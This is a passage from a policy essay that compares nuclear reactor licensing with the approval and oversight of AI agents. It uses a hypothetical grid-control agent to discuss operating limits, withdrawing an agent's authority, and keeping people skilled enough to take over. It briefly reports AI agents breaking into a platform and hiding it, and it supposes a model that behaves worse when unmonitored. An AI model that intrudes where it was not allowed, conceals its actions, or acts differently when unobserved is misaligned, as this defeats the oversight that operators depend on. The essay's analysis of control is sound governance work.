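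OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government also lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, but Sexton notes that it did not explain why or say what had changed to make the models safe. The government reportedly finished the rules for its voluntary program in early August, about a month after it cleared OpenAI's launch, and declined to publish them.

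Critics with different politics called this licensing. The Center for American Progress, on the left, fears that a president could hold back one company's model and release a competitor's, or give one political party early access. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and co-wrote the paper on regulating companies instead of models, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request until a standard existed. But they approved OpenAI's in twelve days, which suggests that they were willing to decide without one.

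Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the outcome. But neither he nor the Center for American Progress thought the security concern was necessarily wrong. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a process set by law and based on technical facts.

At Flamanville, EDF knew in advance what evidence the regulator wanted at each hold point. Anthropic had no list of required evidence, so it could not know which test or repair would bring its models back.

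### Five arrangements that might replace this

Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, tentatively proposes a five-member commission modeled partly on the NRC. It would have the power to investigate, write rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders, but he leaves open whether it should license anything. He would prefer it to be independent but doubts that Congress can still make it so. A president could publicly promise not to fire members without cause, which would carry some political weight but no legal force.

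CAISI already exists, and developers can submit models to it voluntarily. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, less than a sixth of the cost of training a leading model in 2024, and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Ball reports that senior officials fired a new director within days and that the remaining staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared.

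Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote two bills that would instead have the government license private companies, called independent verification organizations, to check developers. They published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Both were still proposals when Sexton wrote about them on August 20.

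The fourth group is the outside auditors to be hired under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

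| Candidate | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Perhaps AI companies, if the law requires it | Courts, and in practice a president who can fire its members | Only in emergencies, unless Congress adds licensing |
| CAISI today | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department and the president | No |
| Private verifiers, Great American AI Act draft | The developer | A court, which decides whether to block a model | No, but a state or federal attorney general can go to court |
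| Private verifiers, FRONTIER Act | The developer | The Secretary of Commerce | No, but they must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably the company that hires them | That company, which can ignore the findings | No |

Only Sunstein's commission might be able to refuse approval on its own authority, but it would be exposed to the president's influence. The private verifiers are less exposed to that influence but can only warn of problems. Their limited power may also have a constitutional reason, since courts have generally allowed private bodies to help regulate an industry only if a public agency supervises them.

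Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University helped develop the idea of private verifiers. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), she explains that under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts, would set the acceptable level of risk, and the verifiers would test against that level. She argues that the government can't just run the tests itself because adequate tests don't exist yet, and that a market would attract the money and people to invent them. Ball adds that testers need salaries and computing power that government agencies struggle to provide. He has ties to Fathom, the group where Hadfield and others worked on the idea.

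*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from the same shortage but reaches the opposite conclusion. ARI points out that no private market in such checks exists yet, so it wants the government to do the work at first and hand it over gradually if good private testers appear. Even then, the government would approve the testers and keep the power to act when they failed.

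ARI's order seems safer for the grid agent, because an agency that has never done the testing itself will have trouble noticing if the first private testers do poor work. But ARI's plan needs a competent government tester from the start, and CAISI's treatment in 2026 gives reason to doubt there would be one. A workable compromise might be for private experts to do most of the testing while a public body assigns them, pays them from a levy and makes the decision.

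Sexton points out that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. None of these proposals focuses on what happens after release, when a grid company decides how much authority to give an agent. FERC and the reliability corporation know more about that decision than an AI commission would, but less about AI, so they would probably have to make it together with whoever examined the model.

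### What an outside evaluator could see

The best recent evidence on access comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

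METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speedup, perhaps 80 percent, but was very unsure of that figure.

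Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

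METR saw the evidence despite the cuts. NRC staff likewise read trade secrets that are withheld from the public, so secrecy alone would not prevent an approving body from doing its job. But the NRC's advisory committee can examine the same secret documents and criticize the staff's conclusions, while METR's readers have to trust METR unless Anthropic gives a second group access to the evidence.

A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows the value of seeing both versions. In its public risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this more likely too high than too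 low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but it would have left a regulator who read nothing else too confident. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

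In a harsher review dated May 8, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly broad questions. To its credit, Anthropic still gave METR access again that August. An approving body could not depend on such goodwill. The grid agent's developer might be less patient with a critic that could also cost it a sale, so the body would need a legal right to the information.

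It would also need many more people. METR's assessment covered one question at one company, and it took longer than the six weeks now between some developers' releases.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Interviews help an outside reviewer only if employees feel free to answer. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

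The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak, lead author of the control safety case described earlier, reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

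An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell an outside group, and the researchers might have broken a reasonable rule while trying to do their jobs. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions in full.

Since 1978, federal law has forbidden nuclear employers to punish workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC. A worker who is fired for this can complain to the Department of Labor, which investigates and can order the employer to take the worker back. An AI approving body would need a similar law that also covers conversations with any private testers the body appoints. Without one, an engineer who knew why the grid agent kept misreading a sensor might have to risk their job to tell the people deciding on step 3.

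## Operating limits, inspection and withdrawal of authority

The seventh premise is that an engineer who reports a fault in the grid agent achieves little unless somebody can then withdraw the agent's authority. Nuclear regulators can order a plant to shut down, but they seldom need to, because the license sets conditions under which operators must shut it down themselves, and that is usually enough.

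### Limits with deadlines

These instructions are in the technical specifications, which Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, describes as an appendix to the operating license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* lists several kinds, three of which matter most here:

- **Safety limits** protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. One example is the highest pressure allowed in the cooling system. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operators must shut it down and cannot restart it until the NRC agrees.
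- **Limiting conditions for operation** state the least equipment that must be working. If the plant falls short, the operators must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.
- **Surveillance requirements** are the tests and inspections that show whether the plant meets the other two, such as starting each emergency generator once a month.

A limiting condition usually comes with a deadline. A typical plant with two emergency generators may run for 72 hours while one is broken. If the repair takes longer, the operators have 6 hours to stop the chain reaction and 36 to cool the reactor down. The safety analysis assumes that the plant can survive the failure of any one piece of safety equipment. As the NRC explains, a plant that has lost its spare no longer meets that assumption, so the specifications limit how long it may stay in that condition. They also cover situations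 that aren't specifically listed. In one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, operators in such a situation must stop the chain reaction immediately and cool the reactor within the next 36 hours, unless they fix the problem first.

Shutting down a reactor immediately can be riskier than keeping it running, because a shutdown can disturb the flow of water that carries heat away. If the backup cooling is already broken, shutting down could cause the emergency the operators were trying to avoid. An NRC analysis compared the risks of the two options in this situation. Its data included 39 losses of the main water supply in 66 years of reactor operation, and the result depended mostly on how often a shutdown would cause such a loss. At plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the rules require operators who exceed a safety limit to correct the problem or stop the process, unless stopping "would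 further reduce the margin of safety".

An owner that loses its authority to run a reactor keeps its duties, because the fuel still needs cooling. The American rules on technical specifications continue to apply after the NRC withdraws permission to operate. In Britain, ONR says the company remains responsible until it has cleaned up the site well enough for ONR to remove the license.

### Peach Bottom

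The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. It grades each plant using both NRC findings and figures the owner reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. According to GAIN's *Frequently Asked Regulatory Questions*, the owner alone is responsible for finding and fixing problems.

If lesser measures aren't enough, the NRC can order changes to a license, suspend it or revoke it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC had issued only one enforcement order shutting down an operating plant in its first 28 years.

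That order concerned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On March 24, 1987, an NRC regional office received a report that control room operators there were sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refueling. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), operators and supervisors had at times slept or ignored their duties for at least five months, especially on the night shift, and managers knew or should have known. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, an NRC official testified at a hearing that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were once all asleep at the same time.

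The NRC issued the order because it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). None of the main findings behind the order concerned faulty equipment. Reasonable assurance is also the standard a company must meet to get a license, so the NRC only had to conclude that a reason for granting the license no longer held, without proving that an accident was likely.

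The company had to submit a plan for meeting the NRC's requirements before it could ask to restart. The commissioners lifted the order two years later in a 3-0 vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The agency also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present or former operators, its first against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job*.

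The case is reassuring about the NRC's power but less so about its inspections, because the sleeping had gone on for months before the report arrived. A similar failure could happen at step 2, where the grid company could have a controller at every desk but nobody really checking the agent's commands.

### Davis-Besse

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in several tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, cooling water would pour out of the reactor. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

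FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to delay inspecting the reactor's tubes until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. The plant's technical specifications allowed no leak from this part of the reactor and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the operators found one. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September 2001, NRC staff concluded that running past December without an inspection would not meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

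The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, but it believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which it could get only by shutting the plant down to look. GAO called this a "Catch-22". In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners. The next day the company offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if needed, and shut down by February 16. The NRC accepted within days and dropped the order.

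In March, FirstEnergy found three cracked tubes and a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid in the leaking water had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $640 million. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for the delay, and agreed to pay $28 million.

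The extra six weeks did not cause the damage, which had been developing for at least four years. NRC staff had predicted the cracks fairly well, though not the hole. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked balance, and it rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance on when to shut a plant down. But GAO's criticism of the decision seems right. At Davis-Besse the NRC looked for proof of danger instead of asking, as it had at Peach Bottom, whether it still had grounds for confidence.

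The inspectors had seen many of the signs. Unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the limit was 1 gallon, so nobody pursued it. The leak that did most of the damage was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Workers had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers, but then did so 28 times in under three years. A company official said he had shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rusty deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant. The specialists who might have understood the signs never heard about them, and the NRC continued to give the plant its best grade.

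### When the agent should lose authority

The approving body could write similar conditions into the license for step 3. As before, the figures are invented.

| Condition | Who notices a breach | Time to correct it | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checking program passes a self-test every minute. | A separate timer | None | The timer disconnects the agent, which returns to step 1. |
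| The agent gives its usual answers in the daily test. | The company's engineers | None | Step 2 |
| The program blocks no more than twice the usual number of commands in a week. | The program, which alerts the company and the body | 24 hours to find the cause | Step 2 |
| Each controller has recently run the grid without the agent. | The company, from its shift records | 14 days | Step 1 on enough shifts to catch up |
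| Enough controllers are on duty to take over. | The shift supervisor | 2 hours to call someone in | The agent's limit falls to 10 megawatts per command until help arrives. |

The third condition is a response to Davis-Besse. If the program usually blocks one command a week and starts blocking four, something has changed, even if the grid can easily tolerate four. A fixed limit of 20 would not detect that change.

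The last condition needs an exception because taking authority away could make things worse. If two controllers are ill and the agent drops to step 2, the remaining staff have to check every command on top of their other work. The body should therefore allow the same kind of exception as the rules for reprocessing plants. The company would reduce the harm the agent could do without returning control of the grid to absent staff. It would also have to report the shortage, so that it couldn't use the exception every night.

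Returning to step 2 is enough only if controllers can recognize a bad command. If a faulty sensor feeds both the agent and the controllers' screens, the agent's bad proposals may look sensible to the controllers. The company would then have to return to step 1 or turn the agent off, and the controllers would need another source of information.

Most of these conditions rely on the company to notice its own breaches, as a reactor's technical specifications do. The program could send its log straight to the approving body, so the company could not delay reporting problems. An inspector could also visit without warning, especially at night, and would need to be able to call a specialist about anything odd. This is feasible for twenty grid companies but would be far too expensive for every business that lets an agent manage its purchasing. For most of those businesses, the approving body would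 have to rely on automatic reports and occasional visits.

Some faults will not trigger any condition. Suppose another grid company discovers that the same model behaves worse when it detects that nobody is checking its commands. The approving body would suspect every copy but could not easily prove that a particular one had the fault. To avoid repeating Davis-Besse, the license could let the body act on well-founded suspicion, without proof. After such a discovery, the agent would return to step 2 within three days unless the company showed that its own copy was safe.

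Going back to step 2 should be easier to enforce than a reactor shutdown, because it mainly takes up controllers' time. GAO reported that Davis-Besse's owner spent about $23 million on replacement electricity during a routine 42-day shutdown.

A fault in a model is harder to deal with if all twenty companies depend on it, because they would all need extra staff at once and could not borrow from one another. The French regulator had a similar problem in October 2016, when it suspected that steel parts in many reactors contained too much carbon. It ordered EDF to check five reactors within three months instead of waiting for their next planned shutdowns, which let EDF spread the work out somewhat. An approving body could similarly cut every agent's limits at once and then take the companies back to step 2 a few at a time.

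### People who can still do the work

Just as a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, a grid needs people to run it after the agent stops, so the company needs enough controllers to take over. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Twenty controllers can keep four on duty at all times, with a little to spare for holidays. Eight could not always keep even two on duty, and an order to turn the agent off to prevent a blackout might then cause one.

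Those people must also stay good at the job. The best recent evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without AI.

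The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The result is a warning that the grid company's controllers could also lose skill, but it doesn't show how quickly.

New controllers may never learn the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The experiment covered one short session, but a controller hired after step 3 might work with AI for years.

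A study of airline pilots suggests that thinking skills need more attention than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Most could still handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practiced, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. By analogy, a controller might remember how to switch a line but no longer be able to tell which one to switch.

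The NRC in effect requires reactor operators to practice for at least 56 hours a quarter, and a similar rule would be useful here for the human controllers rather than the agent. If all twenty controllers had to run the grid without the agent for 56 hours each, working four at a time, the agent would be off for 280 of the roughly 2,190 hours in a quarter, or about one hour in eight. The company might schedule this practice only on quiet afternoons, so the license should require some of it during evening peaks and, on a simulator, in storms.

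During those hours of practice, the grid would lose whatever the agent does better. But without the practice, nobody would know whether the company could manage without the agent until it had to. That could happen for reasons unrelated to the grid, as it did for customers of Anthropic's most advanced models when Anthropic shut the models down in June 2026.

### Stopping, restoring and undoing

Stopping an AI system, restoring the arrangement it replaced, and undoing what it did are three different abilities. People often call a decision to use AI reversible because they can turn the system off, but they may be confusing the three. A reactor's operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but replacing the plant's electricity depends on whether other power stations can supply enough. If radioactive material is released, workers can clean up some of it but cannot undo the release.

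AI developers have paid most attention to being able to stop their models. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models Microsoft builds itself. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It says a model must never resist when authorized people correct it, modify it or shut it down completely. A model may not expand its own goals, and other AI agents it gives work to must also obey shutdown instructions (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the code's red lines.

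Microsoft's draft code also requires a model to treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The rule is meant to discourage the model from doing dangerous things to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the issue was urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft asked for comments over six weeks and plans to use a revised code in training its models from 2027.

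The rule about other agents is particularly useful, because an order to stop the grid agent would achieve little if its helper agents kept sending commands. But the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, and the company had not yet trained any model on it. Even after such training, the approving body would need evidence that it had worked, and the grid company would still need its disconnect switch.

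Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. Suppose the agent is moving electricity from one line to another, and someone disconnects the agent after it has opened the first line but before it has closed the second. The grid could be in more danger than if the agent had finished. The license should therefore require the agent to order its commands so that the grid is safe after each one, just as engineers design a reactor so that operators can shut it down at any moment.

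The steps in the grid example do very differently on the three tests.

| Authority | Can people stop the agent? | Can they restore the old arrangement? | Can they undo its actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: advising | Yes | Yes, if controllers still make some forecasts themselves | The agent takes no actions, but controllers may have followed bad advice. |
| Step 2: acting after approval | Yes | Yes, if controllers still read the commands | Usually |
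| Step 3: moving power | Yes | Only with enough practiced controllers | Yes, within about ten minutes |
| Step 3: switching lines | Yes, if the grid is safe after each command | Only with enough practiced controllers | Not always |
| Step 4: running the grid | Yes, but only briefly without another way to run it | Probably not after a few years | No, if it causes a blackout |

Failing the third test should not by itself rule out a step. Grids have automatic relays that cut off some customers within a fraction of a second when supply falls far short of demand. Those customers can't get the lost hours back, but a person would decide too slowly, and waiting could black out everyone. Engineers accept this because the relays follow simple rules and each one disconnects a known amount of demand. The approving body could likewise let an agent take irreversible actions if something outside the agent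 limited the harm and waiting for a person would clearly be worse, but the agent should ask whenever there is time.

The second test matters more for licensing. If nobody can run the grid without the agent, the body cannot suspend the agent's license, refuse to renew it or turn down a bad update without risking a blackout. The emergency off-switch that people keep at the highest autonomy level does not solve this, because using it may be as dangerous as leaving the agent on.

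There is a reasonable case for exceptions to this rule. Telephone companies replaced human operators with automatic exchanges, and nobody now expects them to keep thousands of people ready to connect calls by hand. But those exchanges did a narrow job in a way engineers understood, and the companies could replace a bad exchange with another machine. The grid company might eventually be able to use a simpler automatic system as its backup, one that runs the grid safely but less efficiently. It would have to test this system regularly on the real grid, and the system could not share the agent's model or sensors. A second AI agent would be a weaker substitute, since it might fail for the same reason as the first.

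The body could therefore approve step 4 for a small district that a neighboring control room is ready to take over. It should refuse step 4 for the whole grid until the company has shown that people or a simpler system could run the grid for as long as it would take to approve a replacement agent, which could be a year or more. A government might still decide that the benefits justify giving up the ability to run the grid without the agent. Elected politicians should have to make that decision openly, because the dependence would be permanent and a license with an expiry date would suggest that someone could still refuse to renew it.

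## What slow approval costs

The eighth premise is that the harm a review prevents outweighs the benefits people lose while they wait for it. For example, a grid company that waits a year for step 3 pays controllers to confirm commands that the agent might have sent safely on its own.

### Two ways to be wrong

An approver can err by approving something unsafe, or by refusing or delaying something safe. Without better evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the body requires 300,000 clean commands instead of 3,000, it will stop more bad agents but also hold up good ones for 14 months instead of four days.

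Approving a bad agent is a much easier error to see than delaying a good one. If an agent blacks out a city, investigators will look for the person who approved it. If the approval body delays a good agent, the power cuts the agent would have prevented look like ordinary bad luck. Similarly, when a reactor never opens, pollution from the coal plant that runs in its place can kill people, but their deaths aren't recorded as results of a licensing delay. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. The figure is uncertain, but it shows how much harm delay could do.

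An approver also learns more from approving an unsafe agent than from refusing a safe one. The unsafe agent will probably reveal the mistake eventually, but the safe one never gets the chance to show that the refusal was wrong. An approver that learns only from its visible mistakes will tend to become more cautious.

*Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2025) reproduces the NRC's old mission statement, which covered only the protection of public health, national security and the environment. After Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, the agency added "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy through efficient licensing to its mission. In principle, it now has to consider the harm from delaying safe reactors as well as from approving unsafe ones.

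### How long the NRC takes

In 2021 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, reported that the NRC expected a combined license for a new design to take 3 to 4 years, and the two steps of the older route to take 6 to 7 years in total. These estimates assumed a good application and no serious disputes with NRC staff. *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021) argued that smaller and simpler reactors needed reviews of 1 to 3 years.

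Recent reviews have been much faster. The times below come from the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*; Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*; and two World Nuclear News reports on the latest permits, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) and *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

| Project | Decision | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
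| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Combined license | 2 to 2.5 years | About 3.5 years |
| Hermes 2, small test reactors | Safety review for a construction permit | 14 months | 10 months |
| Kemmerer 1, TerraPower's Wyoming reactor | Safety review for a construction permit | 27 months | 18 months |
| Clinch River 1, Tennessee | Construction permit | 17 months | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | Construction permit | 18 months | 18 months |

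The comparison slightly understates how long the newer approvals take. All of the newer reviews concern permission to build, and the companies still need operating licenses. The NRC also counts from the start of its formal review. The Tennessee Valley Authority had applied two months before the formal review began at Clinch River, and the Long Mott permit came more than 19 months after the application.

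Much of the improvement came from the NRC running reviews by lawyers, managers and the advisory committee in parallel. Each used to wait for the one before, so together they sometimes took up a third of the schedule. Finan calculates that running them in parallel accounts for eight months of the difference between the first schedule for Kemmerer and the one for Clinch River. Clinch River also had an approved site, and the NRC could use the Canadian regulator's analysis of the same design.

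President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide on one to keep an existing reactor running. These deadlines can be paused only if the applicant fails to do its part. The law firm Pillsbury compares the 18 months with a 25-month deadline in the ADVANCE Act.

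The order caps how much the NRC can charge for its work, and NRC (2026) put these caps into effect on August 17. If a review runs over, the agency may have to finish it at its own expense. The order does not approve an application automatically when time runs out.

Several other rules followed, including Part 53, an optional new licensing route. An NRC official expects it to produce approvals within 18 months and to cut application costs by at least half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC has also published a rule extending new design certifications from 15 years to 40.

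Hearings requested by opponents often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now finish in about a year. They will start once the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. The broader overhaul proposed in July would let the NRC renew operating licenses for 40 years at a time instead of 20, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

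The staff also use AI to find precedents and compare documents. In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said AI was shortening reviews by months (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). An approving body for AI could use the same tools, although a model that helped judge its own successor might share the successor's faults.

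### The NRC and the decline of reactor building

The critics' case begins with a comparison in the president's order. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two of the reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

Review times alone would not explain this, but critics also blame the rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded changes to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. If a company has borrowed $5 billion at 10 percent, each year of delay costs it $500 million in interest. Critics also object to the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which sets no level at which reductions can stop. The NRC also charged by the hour, so a longer review brought in more money.

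The same could happen to AI. If the approving body took the blame for every blackout and got no credit for good agents, it might keep adding conditions until no grid company thought step 3 was worth applying for. That could end the use of AI agents in control rooms even if the body never refused an application.

This argument is serious, but the timing fits it poorly. Orders for American reactors peaked in 1973, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered during the rest of the decade. The NRC did not open until 1975, and the Three Mile Island accident was in 1979. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates then made large projects harder to finance. Critics can correctly reply that the NRC's predecessor was already tightening its rules.

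Later experience is better evidence. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses for 14 reactors. Companies completed the two at Vogtle, abandoned two at the Summer plant in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and had not begun building the other ten when the president issued the order. Finan notes that some of the license reviews took six to nine years, largely because the applicants slowed down to save money or wait for a better market.

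Licensing the two new reactors at Vogtle took 3.5 years, and the first entered service 11 years later. The two reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In a draft analysis, the NRC estimated that Part 53 could save industry and the agency $54 million to $68 million per applicant, roughly 0.2 percent of Vogtle's cost.

Regulation can raise construction costs too, but the evidence is mixed. Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers, accounted for over half of the increase in American plants' costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. However, some of the extra supervision was probably needed to satisfy the rules, so it is hard to separate the cost of supervision from the cost of regulation.

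Other countries have built reactors under demanding regulators. The United Arab Emirates built four large Korean reactors between 2012 and 2024, under a regulator whose first head had run the NRC's staff. The NRC certified a version of the same design in 2019, but no American company has started to build one. France is a better example for the critics. It built more than 50 reactors before its regulator became independent in 2006, then took 17 years to build Flamanville 3. But France had also gone years without building reactors, and its contractors had lost experience.

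When the Tennessee Valley Authority received its construction permit for Clinch River in 2026, it had no construction date and was still negotiating over who would share the cost. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, which also received its permit in 2026, expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and has named "capital affordability" as one of its concerns. Permission is no longer what is holding up construction at these two sites, though a year or two is too short to judge the reforms.

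The NRC probably made reactors slower and more expensive to build, especially when it changed its requirements partway through. There is much less support for the claim that it alone ended reactor construction. The lesson for AI is that an unexpected requirement late in a project can add more delay and expense than a long review at the start. Once the approving body has published what evidence it requires, it should therefore ask for more only if it has a strong safety reason.

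### The charge that speed is now the danger

By contrast, Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, argue that governments are weakening nuclear safety to supply electricity to AI companies. These companies have asked for 5 to 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, and a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. Some of them also invest in the firms that would build their reactors, which Guerra and Khlaaf see as a conflict of interest.

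Guerra and Khlaaf first object that the 18-month limit applies to every type of reactor, including designs with no safety record. They also object to the order's criticism of the usual model of radiation risk, which assumes that harm rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. They accept that evidence about very low doses is weak, but international scientific bodies still consider this model the best basis for protection, and the order contains no tested replacement. They point out that the rule on keeping doses low already takes cost into account. Where regulators apply it too strictly, Guerra and Khlaaf would correct the practice and keep the rule.

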